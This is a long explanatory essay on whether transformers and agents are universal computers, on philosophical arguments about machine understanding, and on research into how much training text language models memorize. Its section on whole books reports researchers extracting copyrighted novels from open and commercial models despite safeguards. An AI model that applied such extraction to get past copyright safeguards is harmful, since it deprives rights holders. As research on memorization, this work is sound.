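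A machine with a fixed amount of memory is a finite-state machine. It has a limited number of possible states and cannot distinguish more cases than that. Suppose it has to read two long strings and say whether they are identical. There are more possible first strings than states, so at least two different first strings leave the machine in the same state. If the second string matches one of these, the machine gives the same answer whichever of the two came first, so it is wrong in one case. Cui and colleagues note that such a system also can't recognize every palindrome or check every binary addition.

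The second manager is the queue that Schuurmans and colleagues used. If each pass adds one token and removes one, the text never gets longer than the original input, so a Turing machine with that much tape can simulate the system. Computer scientists call this memory limit linear space. It is enough to check palindromes and additions, and to try every solution to a logic puzzle one at a time, reusing the same tape.

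Cui and colleagues also proved the converse, that a fixed transformer with a queue can compute whatever a linear-space machine can. Schuurmans and colleagues had already shown that a table of rules for pairs of symbols is enough for this, so Cui and colleagues only had to build a transformer that follows any such table. Their transformer has a single layer and a window of two tokens. Attention produces two different mixtures of the two symbols, and the next part of the network recovers the symbols from these mixtures. The network has one unit for each possible pair, which switches on when that pair is in the window, and the network then outputs that pair's entry in the table.

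For the system to be universal rather than limited to linear space, the model must sometimes add two tokens before the window moves. Cui and colleagues sketch a small software change that allows this with a model that produces one token per pass. The software calls the model twice with the same two symbols, putting a different control token in front each time, and keeps both outputs.

Schuurmans (2023) tested a transformer with memory that it can read and write. The transformer supplies a Turing machine's rules and the memory serves as its tape, so the system is universal if the memory can grow. The most powerful of these systems therefore doesn't need a larger transformer than the weakest.

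Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that even an unlimited window doesn't remove the need for a context manager if the precision and all the weights stay fixed. They consider inputs such as 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., where each extra "+ 1" should change the answer. With rounded arithmetic, the codes that mark positions eventually repeat, and very small attention weights round down to zero, so beyond some length the transformer can no longer give a different answer for every sum. This doesn't contradict Li and Wang, whose position codes change as the window grows.

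Exact arithmetic would only partly solve the problem. Qiao and colleagues show that, in a text of n tokens, changing one token before the last shifts the network's final scores by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, where L is the number of layers. This bound goes to zero as n grows, and so does the margin by which the model scores the right next token above the others. But the constant can be enormous. For example, if one token has an attention score 20 higher than every other token, it still gets 99.8% of the attention in a window of a million tokens.

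### Why a laptop is finite too

Counting the possible windows is a quicker way to show that a deployed model is not universal. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million, there are 100,000 to the power of a million, or 10^5,000,000, different full windows. If the software always picks the most probable token and keeps only what fits in the window, the next token depends only on the window's current contents. The system is therefore a finite-state machine, and if it runs long enough without stopping, it must return to an earlier window and repeat itself forever.

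A language model with finite memory has a finite number of possible states, so it must eventually stop or repeat itself. The same is true of a laptop, which with 16 gigabytes of working memory has about 10 to the power of 40 billion possible states. No physical computer has unlimited memory, and neither does a person with a pencil and all the paper in the world. People still call a laptop a universal computer because its design lets it run any program that fits in its memory. Finite size alone therefore doesn't show that a language model is a lesser kind of machine.

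Akhlaghpour made the finite-state argument in an early version of his post, assuming that every transformer has a built-in maximum length. He withdrew it after readers pointed out that the design sets no maximum. He also regards limited precision as an implementation detail, since anyone can run the same model with more digits, just as they can buy a computer with more memory. Cui and colleagues count the context window and the precision as part of the system. Both positions can be right, because Cui and colleagues are describing the product as people use it, while Akhlaghpour is describing the design.

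The window provides about two megabytes of memory, because specifying one of 10^5,000,000 possible texts takes about 17 million bits. A personal computer had about that much memory around 1990. The network also stores many intermediate numbers while it runs, but it calculates them from the text in the window, so they hold no further information about the past.

### When the limits matter in practice

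The limit on a single pass matters when a model has to answer immediately. A model that must give the final position of the cups in its first token can use only the computation in one pass through its layers. If it can write intermediate steps before answering, that limit no longer applies, and what it can compute depends on how many tokens it may write.

The memory limit matters when a task depends on exact details of text that the software has removed. A summary of 1,000 tokens can carry at most about 17,000 bits. That may be enough for the plot of a novel, but a list of 10,000 random ten-digit account numbers contains about 330,000 bits. If the software has replaced the list with such a summary, no model, however capable, can recover every number.

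Software that lets a model save files avoids this problem, because the model can look up the list again. Cui and colleagues mention that coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can shorten old text into summaries. But these tools can also read and write files and run programs, so the proof about summaries does not apply to them. Their memory is limited by the size of the disk, which can be increased without changing the model.

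Qiao and colleagues tested a simple version of such a system on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operations. In one condition, a model had to work out the whole expression in a single response, which could include written reasoning. In the other, the software stored the expression, asked the model for the next operation and then its result, and put the result back into the expression. With 30 operations, the step-by-step system beat the single response by 23, 18 and 35 percentage points for the three models. On short expressions it sometimes did no better or even worse, because each extra call could introduce a mistake.

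Qiao and colleagues present this as support for their theorems, but an expression with 30 operations fits easily into any current context window, and the models failed long before they reached any limit on memory or precision. For GLM4.5-air, one of the models tested, the step-by-step system reduced mathematical errors from 341 to 126, though formatting errors rose from 11 to 90. The experiment shows that smaller steps can make a model more reliable at a task it could already do in principle.

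### Must a universal system be able to run for ever?

There are two other arguments for much stricter limits. The first appears in Logrus Global's *Why no AGI can be built with language models*, notes on a talk that Ryan Cotterell, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, gave in May 2024. According to the notes, a language model always stops because it is by definition a probability distribution over finite strings, whereas a Turing machine may run forever. The notes' conclusion is that no language model is Turing-complete and none can be a general-purpose reasoner.

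*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2022) proves that a transformer eventually stops writing with probability 1. The numbers inside a transformer of fixed depth stay within fixed bounds however long the text gets, and softmax gives every token a probability above zero. The token that ends the text therefore always has at least some minimum probability p above zero. The chance that the model is still writing after t tokens is at most (1 − p)^t, which shrinks to zero as t grows.

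But this theorem assumes that tokens are drawn at random from the model's full distribution. If the software always takes the most probable token, the end token can have a positive probability at every step and never be chosen. The proof in the University of Notre Dame lecture notes uses this rule, and its transformer never gives an answer when the Turing machine it simulates never halts. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2024) instead replaces softmax with a function that can give a token a probability of exactly zero, and proves that transformers with intermediate steps can then match any Turing machine that makes random choices.

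Even with random draws, the theorem implies little about what a model can work out. If the chance of stopping is one in a trillion at each step, the average text will be a trillion tokens long. A laptop with a small chance of breaking down each day also stops with probability one, but it can still run programs. A system that must always stop cannot imitate a program that never does, but such a program never delivers a final answer. Human reasoners stop too, so always stopping does not show that a system cannot reason in general.

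### Does the cost of a forward pass rule out harder tasks?

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, start from the amount of computation that attention requires. For a text of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, a forward pass takes roughly N² × d operations, whatever the text is about. They measured 109,243,372,873 operations for every 17-token prompt they gave to a small Llama model. They argue that a system cannot correctly do a task that needs more operations than the system performs. They conclude that a language model, or an agent based on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate" on such tasks and cannot check other agents' solutions to them.

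The argument counts the operations in one pass, but a model makes a new pass for every token it writes. One of its examples is to list every string of k tokens from a given set. With two tokens and k = 10 there are 1,024 strings, and the number doubles each time k goes up by one. The length of the written list and the number of passes grow at the same rate. To write the next string, the model only has to count up by one in binary.

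Their proof uses the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. By this theorem, machines given sufficiently more total time for a task can solve problems that they could not solve before. A model that keeps writing has no fixed total of N² × d operations, so the theorem does not apply to it in the way their proof requires.

Their examples also don't always require more computation than a single pass performs. They say that multiplying two n × n matrices is out of reach for large n because it takes about n³ operations. But the prompt has to contain both matrices, which together have 2n² entries. For n = 100, the prompt length N is at least 20,000 tokens, so N² is at least 400 million, while n³ is one million.

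Another example is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest one. Assuming the checker can use no shortcuts, Sikka and Sikka calculate that it must compare about 10^17 routes. A standard method from the 1960s, which builds up the best routes through smaller groups of cities, needs about 400 million steps, so the 10^17 figure does not show that the problem is hard.

They rejected the objection that reasoning models write many tokens before they answer, for two reasons. The first is that each token still comes from the same limited operation, which may be too weak for the step it has to perform. But any computation can be divided into Turing machine steps, and the universality proofs show that one pass is enough for such a step. The second reason, which is sound, is that the number of reasoning tokens is far too small for many complex tasks. A model with a budget of 100,000 tokens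 cannot write out a list of a million strings or do a calculation by hand that takes a billion written steps. Every computer with a time limit has a similar restriction, and an agent can often avoid this one by writing and running a short program.

The number of operations also doesn't explain the limits of a single pass. Tracking five cups through a thousand shuffles takes a few thousand operations, and even a small model performs billions for each token. If one pass fails on long lists of shuffles, the reason is that the model performs its operations in parallel within a fixed number of layers, while the task needs them done in sequence.

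Sikka and Sikka add that their result is about individual models and that "multiple LLMs working together can obviously achieve higher abilities". With that concession, they give up most of their claim about agents. Qiao and colleagues proved that an agent with two transformers, one that decides when to stop and one that carries out the steps, is universal. They also showed that a single transformer with two different prompts can do both jobs.

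## Whether a system without understanding is limited in what it can output

A lack of understanding limits what a system can output only if some outputs require understanding. For example, people often argue that language models will never be able to diagnose patients because they don't understand medicine. Even if the models understand nothing, this conclusion doesn't follow without the premise that only a system that understands medicine could make correct diagnoses.

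The two best-known arguments against understanding in machines differ on whether a lack of understanding limits what a system can output. Searle held that it does not, since he let the man in his Chinese room answer as well as a native speaker. Bender and Koller assumed that it does when they predicted that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. People who cite the Chinese room and then list things that language models will never do are combining Searle's conclusion that machines lack understanding with a prediction that comes from Bender and Koller.

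Rapaport sets out three statements that can't all be true:

1. Anything that passes the Turing test can think.
2. Current language models pass the Turing test.
3. Current language models are stochastic parrots that do not think.

A system passes the Turing test if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it and with a person can't tell which is which. Someone who accepts the third statement has to reject one of the others. Searle would reject the first. Someone who rejects the second is making a claim about what the models write, which we can check by testing them.

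In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains that critics of AI often support a claim about minds with a claim about what computers can do. They say that no computer could have a mind because no computer will ever compose symphonies or fall in love. When asked about a program that did all those things, they tend to add more items to the list. Aaronson suspects that many of them never thought AI was impossible in principle, only very difficult.

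### Block's machine

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that could hold any hour-long conversation sensibly but had "the intelligence of a toaster". There are only finitely many strings of sentences that people could type in an hour. Block imagined a team of programmers going through them all and storing in the machine the ones in which the second speaker's remarks are all sensible. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. If the judge then types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. To give the machine a consistent personality, the programmers might choose the replies that one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would have given.

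If Block's machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers had already thought of it. Block compares this to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His games look brilliant until you find out how he plays them. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, which behaviour alone does not reveal.

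If Block is right that his machine understands nothing, it is also a logically possible counterexample to the missing premise, because it can give any answer that an hour's conversation calls for. The premise could still be true of machines that someone could build.

Some critics don't accept Block's verdict. According to *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal process, shows its lack of intelligence. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that nobody needs to have written the answers. Someone could start with a program that models a human mind and apply automatic optimization rules until only a table was left. McDermott thinks we should then grant the table whatever mental states we would grant the original program. Block's defenders could answer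 that any thinking took place while the table was being filled. Either way, a table would be enough to produce the conversation.

Aaronson uses a similar table to show that no theorem about uncomputable functions can prove that computers will fail the Turing test. He assumes that two people never exchange more than 10^20 bits of information before one decides that the other is conscious. A table with the next reply for every possible exchange up to that length is finite, so a computer with enough memory could look up each reply. Anyone who thinks computers must fail the test has to argue that every program that could pass would need an impossible amount of time or memory.

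Aaronson was criticizing Penrose, who argued from Gödel's theorem that human mathematicians can do things no computer can. Penrose had considered the table and replied that a computer might hold the right answers by luck, but that this would not explain how anyone decides which mathematical statements are true. Aaronson regards this reply as a retreat, because Penrose had promised to identify a task that computers could not do and was now discussing how they do it.

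In 2011 Aaronson saw no compelling evidence that a program would need impossible resources to pass a Turing test, and little hope of proving that it would. Language models have since made the idea much less plausible. A model with 405 billion weights takes up about 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and it can converse about almost any subject. People still dispute whether such models pass a strict Turing test, but they come far closer than a program that only looked up replies in 800 gigabytes of stored conversations could.

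### The summation room

Block knew that nobody could build his machine. By his rough estimate, it would have to store 10^1500 conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that, for his argument, the machine only had to be logically possible. That is enough to refute a definition of intelligence in terms of behaviour, but it shows little about how a real machine produces its answers.

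In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque therefore replaced the Chinese room with a "summation room". A person who cannot add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their sums. In one version he uses Book A, which has ten billion chapters, each divided into ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. He uses the first number on the list to choose a chapter, the second to choose a section, and continues this way through the list. At the end he finds a number of up to twelve digits and copies it out, so he always gives the right sum by looking it up rather than adding.

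Book A lets a person give all the right answers without knowing how to add, which seems to support Searle, but it would need an entry for each of the 10^200 possible lists. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, so each atom would have to store 10^100 sums. A shorter book with 10^20 of the sums would be no use either, because the chance of finding a random list in it would be one in 10^180.

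Book B is the size of a pamphlet and also gives the right sum every time. It contains a table of the sums of any two digits, which has 100 entries, and four short procedures for using it. One of them adds a single digit to a three-digit number. To add 7 to 158, the person goes through these steps:

- Look up 7 and 8, which gives 15. Write 5 and carry 1.
- Look up 1 and 5, which gives 06. Write 6 and carry 0.
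- Look up 0 and 1, which gives 01. Write 1.

The result is 165. Another procedure repeats this for a column of twenty digits, and the last procedure works through the ten columns from right to left. Levesque says a person who follows Book B really is adding.

Levesque also considers a Book C, for a person with a device that stores the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers. It holds 10^20 entries, about the most anyone could build when he was writing. The person uses it repeatedly to work through the list. Levesque counts this as adding too, because it is like ordinary column addition with ten billion digits instead of ten. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the person would just be looking up the answer in one step.

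By Levesque's standard, adding means taking the numbers apart, looking up or working out the pieces, and combining the results in a way that would also work for longer lists. Any book that is small enough to physically exist and gets all the sums right must contain such a method. The method can differ from the one children learn at school and still count as addition. Multiplication also has more than one method. In 1962 Anatoly Karatsuba and Yuri Ofman published one that takes far fewer steps for long numbers than the school method.

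The same reasoning applies to a language model. It could easily have stored the answer to 7 + 5, so a correct answer doesn't show how the model got it. But there are too many sums of twenty ten-digit numbers for it to have stored all the answers. If it gets nearly all of a random selection right without using a calculator, it must be running some procedure on the digits.

Levesque draws the much stronger conclusion that Searle would come to know Chinese if he memorized the rulebook. He says that a person who memorizes Book B knows how to add, even if he has never heard of addition and doesn't realize he is doing it. Since no real book could produce the sums without real addition, Levesque thinks it even less likely that a book could produce Chinese conversation without real knowledge of Chinese.

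The size of the table doesn't show that a system understands because it runs a procedure. A pocket calculator also runs a procedure on digits, but few people would say it understands numbers. Searle can accept that the rulebook contains a complicated procedure, since he never said it was a list of answers. He would still say that the man who follows it doesn't know which symbol means "hamburger". Levesque has shown that the right answers require a procedure, but he and Searle disagree about whether running it amounts to understanding.

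### How long a table could keep up a conversation

Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculated how long a lookup table like Block's could keep up a conversation if it were as big as the universe. According to quantum theory, no region smaller than about 10^-35 metres across can store a bit. At one bit per region of that size, the observable universe could hold at most 10^184 bits, which Shieber rounded up to 10^200. English text carries only about one bit of information per character, because so much of it is predictable. There are therefore roughly 2^n plausible texts of n characters, and 2^n passes 10^200 when n is about 670, which is about 140 words or less than a minute of speech. Even with 10^1200 bits, the table could cover less than five minutes.

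*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) also accounts for the time needed to fetch an answer. Most of a memory as large as the universe would be billions of light years away, too far to use in a conversation. This reduces the longest conversation the machine could handle from about 37 seconds to 27. With a more realistic memory, one mile in radius and holding a terabit in every cubic centimetre, the limit is less than six seconds. Speech carries about 17 bits a second, so every extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000.

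We can use the same method to estimate how much conversation a language model could cover if its weights were just a table. The 405 billion weights mentioned above contain about 6.5 trillion bits, or roughly 2^43. At five bits per word, that is enough for every plausible conversation of about eight words. A model of this size therefore cannot respond sensibly to long and varied conversations by looking up each one as a whole.

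But a judge sees only a few conversations, and a machine could have stored those few. Shieber deals with this by comparing the test to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If you throw many darts and three quarters land on red, red very probably covers at least half of the board. Similarly, if a machine could respond sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance of it doing so in at least 75 of 100 randomly chosen ones would be less than one in 500. With 750 out of 1,000, the chance is about one in 10^27.

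The darts have to be random, but human judges don't choose their questions randomly. They often ask the same things, so a machine might do well with stored replies to common remarks. Block suggested a machine that combined a fairly small store of conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA (1966), which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words and giving stock replies. If someone mentioned a father, it might ask, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Although ELIZA understood nothing, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

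McDermott doubts that such tricks could make the table small enough. He estimates that a judge limited to 500 characters of mostly common words could make about 10^367 different remarks at each turn. Over fifty turns, that gives about 10^18,350 conversations. (McDermott gives 10^17,500, apparently because of a multiplication error.) He argues that to shrink the table to a manageable size, a programmer would have to represent knowledge and keep track of a topic, which is what AI researchers try to do.

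A compact system that answers a wide range of freely chosen questions well must therefore be computing its answers. The calculations do not show which procedure it uses, or whether it has one general procedure or thousands of narrow ones. To find out, researchers have to look inside the network, as some have done to find the circuits models use for arithmetic.

The calculations also do not show that the system understands. Some of Searle's critics argue that a compact program could hold a conversation only if it had concepts and could reason, and that it would therefore have a mind. Aaronson is reluctant to take a position on this argument, but finds it very interesting because it implies that a program could have a mind while a table with exactly the same behaviour had none, and that the difference would be the program's efficiency. Shieber claims only to have removed Block's objection to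 the Turing test, and says that some other argument might still show that passing the test is not enough for intelligence.

Block himself described a machine that he thought was unintelligent even though it has no table of conversations. It calculates the movements of every particle in your body to work out what you would type in reply to any message. Unlike the table, it doesn't have to grow with the length of the conversation. Block also doubted that a robot would be thinking if it worked out your responses from a theory of your psychological processes. Shieber finds this second claim hard to distinguish from Searle's, and reports that Block later said it went too far.

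### From universality to a mind

People who think that language models understand sometimes make the opposite mistake, arguing that language models can think because transformers can carry out any computation and thinking is a kind of computation. Many very simple systems can also carry out any computation, so this ability doesn't show that a system can think.

One of them is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented around 1970. It takes place on an endless grid of squares, each of which is alive or dead. At every step, a live square stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes alive if exactly three are. All other squares die or stay dead. Mathematicians have proved that patterns on this grid can work as wires, logic gates and memory, so the game is universal.

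Tag systems, which the logician Emil Post studied in the 1920s, have even simpler rules and are closely related to the queue that Schuurmans and his co-authors ran on Gemini. In one example, each step adds letters to the end of a string depending on its first letter ("bc" for a, "a" for b and "aaa" for c), then deletes the first two letters. Starting from aaa, the system produces abc, cbc, caaa and aaaaa. It has turned 3 a's into 5, which is (3 × 3 + 1) / 2, and it applies the same formula to any odd number of a's greater than one. Some tag systems with more rules are universal.

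The rules of the Game of Life can run any program, as can some tag systems and the list of 2,027 rules for pairs of symbols. If this universality were enough for a mind, all of them would have minds, but almost nobody thinks that the Game of Life or a tag system understands anything.

A defender could answer that an enormous Game of Life pattern that simulated a human brain would have a mind, even though the game's rules do not. This answer relies on computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for having a mind. It is a form of functionalism, which defines a mental state by what causes it and what it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mental states defined this way to doorstops, which can be made of anything that holds a door open.

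Critics of functionalism say it implies that very strange things have minds. In a 1978 paper, Block imagined the whole population of China telephoning each other in the same pattern as the signals between nerve cells in the brain of someone in pain. If functionalism is true, it seems that the population as a whole would be in pain, even if everybody in it felt fine. Anatoly Mickevich used a similar idea in a 1961 story, in which 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass each other binary numbers for four hours. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

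David Cole replies by imagining a man whose nerve cells are all conscious. The cells would find it absurd that releasing chemicals to each other could produce somebody who understands English, and they would be wrong. The example shows that we shouldn't put much trust in what seems absurd from the point of view of a system's parts, though it doesn't show that functionalism is true.

With functionalism included, the argument for understanding in a language model has three premises:

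1. Running a certain computation is enough for understanding.
2. A Turing machine can carry out that computation.
3. This particular language model is carrying it out.

Universality is relevant only to what follows from the second premise. If a Turing machine can carry out the computation, so can some transformer with enough room to write. This gives the third premise no support, because a system that can carry out a computation isn't necessarily doing so, just as a laptop that can simulate a hurricane isn't simulating one when it is only playing music.

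The premises are also about understanding, so a conclusion about consciousness would need a separate argument. Searle came to treat the two as closely connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who reject this connection might hold that a program can create understanding without creating consciousness, or that a robot could be as conscious as a dog without understanding language.

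Even a successful demonstration might not show that the language model itself understands. Suppose someone put a program for a Chinese speaker's mind on the queue and had Gemini apply the 2,027 rules to it for long enough. If functionalism is true, this would produce something that understands Chinese. But Gemini would only be looking up pairs of symbols, and the knowledge of Chinese would be in the text on the queue. A functionalist could say that the model understands only if the right computation took place in its ordinary use and depended on what it learned in training.

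### Is there a fact about what a system computes?

The third premise also assumes there is a fact about which computation a system performs. Searle denied this when he said the wall behind him was running WordStar. If he was right, what a system computes could not be what gives it a mind, because what it computes would depend on the observer.

A small machine that tracks whether it has received an even or odd number of 1s illustrates his critics' reply. It starts in the state "even", changes state when it receives a 1, and stays the same when it receives a 0. If it receives 1, 1 and 0, its states are even, odd, even, even. Someone could look at an ordinary clock at four successive moments, label its positions "even", "odd", "even" and "even", and claim that it has gone through the same computation.

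But if the second input had been 0, the machine would have stayed in the state "odd", while the clock would still have moved to the position you had labelled "even". The labels describe one run after the fact and give the wrong result for other inputs. Chalmers and others therefore say that a physical system runs a program only if its parts cause each other to change as the program requires, and would do so for inputs it never receives. A computer meets this condition, but a clock or a wall doesn't.

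This answers the claim that everything computes everything, but it still leaves some choice to the observer. Suppose an electronic gate's output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high. If high stands for 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes "and". If low stands for 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the same gate computes "or". Searle could say that this supports his view, because nothing in the circuit determines what the voltages stand for. A functionalist can reply that a mind depends only on the pattern of causes, which doesn't change when someone relabels the voltages.

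In 1989, Maudlin found a problem with the functionalist's reply. He described a machine made of water buckets that runs a program, then replaced it with a much simpler one that goes through the same movements for one particular input. The simple machine cannot handle any other input, so by the critics' own standard it doesn't run the program. Maudlin then attached spare machinery that would take over if the input were different. The whole machine now runs the program, although the spare parts never move. If running the program is enough for consciousness, adding parts that do nothing has made the machine conscious, which is hard to believe.

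This is a serious difficulty for functionalism about consciousness, because consciousness seems to depend on what is actually happening at the time. It is less of a problem for understanding. We say that people understand addition partly because of how they would answer sums nobody has given them, so it isn't strange if understanding depends on idle parts of a system.

Researchers can test causal claims about a trained network by changing a number inside it during a forward pass and checking whether the output changes as it would under a proposed procedure. If Searle were right that computation exists only relative to an observer's interpretation, such tests could not show what a model really computes. But then there would also be no fact about whether it merely stitches together likely phrases, because that too is a claim about which computation it carries out.

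## How much of their training text language models copy

Researchers can test part of the claim that language models only repeat their training data by checking how much text the models copy, without deciding what the models understand. Some models can reproduce whole books almost word for word, but most of the longer phrases that models write in ordinary use don't appear in the text researchers have searched.

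### Testing for memorized text

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition that many later studies share. A model has memorized a passage if it produces the passage word for word when given the text just before it in the training data, with the software always picking the most probable next token. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", it has memorized the number.

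Researchers usually test for copying by giving a model 50 tokens of its training text and checking whether it produces the next 50. Fifty tokens is about 38 words of ordinary prose. A match of this length is very unlikely to be luck. Even if a model gave each correct token a probability of 90%, the chance of getting all 50 right would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

A match still doesn't show that the model memorized the text if it could have produced the text another way. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the prompt contained a passage and told the model to repeat it. The model did this equally well for 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 3,000 that people wrote later. A model can also continue "2, 4, 6, 8" without having seen that list.

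Carlini and colleagues therefore ran the same test on GPT-2, which had trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases. A model of similar size that had trained on the passages completed 40%, so memorization explains most of that model's completions.

The test can also miss copying. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had no chance of reproducing exactly but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five small edits.

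### Size, repetition and longer prompts

Carlini and colleagues studied the GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion weights. The research group EleutherAI had trained them on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text. Larger models copied more, and a tenfold increase in size raised the share of passages they completed by 19 percentage points. Models also completed a passage far more often if the Pile contained many copies of it.

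Longer prompts also led to more copying. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of the original and 65% when given 450, so a short prompt can fail to reveal text that the model has stored.

Carlini and colleagues deliberately included many repeated passages in their sample, so these percentages don't describe the Pile as a whole. They estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of the full collection.

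### Whole books

An average of 1% can hide a lot of copying from particular works. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Starting at every tenth character of each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as memorized if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires the model to give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average.

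Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books in its training data. But it had memorized almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*. About 43% of the Harry Potter book lies in passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel, the figure is 0.12%. Pythia 12B, a smaller model also trained on Books3, would reproduce only 0.08% of the Harry Potter book that reliably.

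Cooper and colleagues then gave Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" from the book's first line and let it continue from its own output. It generated nearly the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so the software inserted the next chapter heading to keep it going.

As a check, the researchers ran the 50-token test on a novel published after the model was trained. Apart from the copyright notice and some well-known quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. The model had about a one in 10 quadrillion chance of producing the most probable of the other passages.

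Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted books, but these don't always work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models from 2025 in *Extracting books from production language models*. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter book.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest nearly exact passage |
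|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank them. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4% doesn't show how much of the book it had stored. The Harry Potter results are also unusual. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less.

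These results refute the claim some AI companies have made in court that models contain only statistical patterns and no copies of particular works. They do not show that models can only copy, since memorizing some texts is compatible with writing new ones.

### How much a model can store

Another way to test the reproduction claim is to compare the size of a model with the size of its training data. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much information a model's weights can hold. They trained small transformers on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a list of 2,048. A random choice among 2,048 options carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704 bits. The strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict one only by storing it.

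After training, Morris and colleagues used each model's probabilities to calculate how many bits someone with the model would need to write the strings down. The amount the model has memorized is the number of bits this saves compared with writing them down without the model. That amount rose as they added strings, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings.

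Meta's smallest Llama 3 model has 8 billion weights. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which is roughly 60 terabytes of plain text at an average of about four characters per English token.

Comparing these two figures directly would be unfair because text compresses well. At about one bit per character, the figure Shieber used for English, the training text would shrink to about 7.5 terabytes, still about 2,000 times what the model could store. Morris and colleagues give the size of the training text as about 7 terabytes. On average, the model has room for one bit per 520 tokens of training text.

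The estimate of 3.6 bits is uncertain. Morris and colleagues got it by training models with at most 20 million weights to memorize random strings, and those models might have stored more with better training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier studies. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method on another family of transformers, trained to memorize random labels, and found only about 0.8 bits.

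Whichever estimate is right, the 8-billion-weight model cannot contain a full copy of its training text. Its weights take up 32 gigabytes at 32 bits each, so even if every bit stored text, they could hold less than half a percent of the compressed training data.

A model with room for 28.8 billion bits could hold about 100,000 books the length of *The Great Gatsby*, if it stored nothing else. The novel has about 271,000 characters, and the estimate assumes that each takes one bit to store. The size of a model therefore doesn't rule out copying on a large scale.

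The calculation also doesn't show what the model has learned instead. A short procedure like the one in Levesque's pamphlet and a table of common phrases would both fit easily in the weights. Someone who thinks that language models stitch together likely phrases can therefore accept the calculation and say that the weights store the phrases.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text from the web, after removing duplicates. When the text was small enough to fit within a model's capacity, the model memorized it. When there was more text than that, the models stored less about individual passages and got better at predicting text they had not seen. With enough text, they correctly completed passages from their training data no more often than new ones, so memory no longer explained their successes. This is consistent with the results on books, because popular books and quotations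 from them appear many times on the web, whereas these experiments excluded duplicates.

If a model gets better at predicting new text, it has learned something that applies beyond its training data. That could be a procedure or a large stock of phrases that many writers use.

### How much of what models write is new

The tests so far look for training text that a model can reproduce when someone tries to extract it. To measure how much models copy when nobody is trying to make them, researchers let a model write and then search its training data for that text. They usually count n-grams, which are sequences of n words or tokens.

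Suppose the training data consist only of "hello world" and the model writes "lloyd", with each letter as a token. Of its four letter pairs, "ll" and "lo" occur in the training data and "oy" and "yd" don't, so half are new. Only one of its three three-letter runs, "llo", occurs there, so two thirds are new. Longer runs are always at least as likely to be new. People also repeat short phrases, so the share of a model's runs that are new means little without the same figure for human writers.

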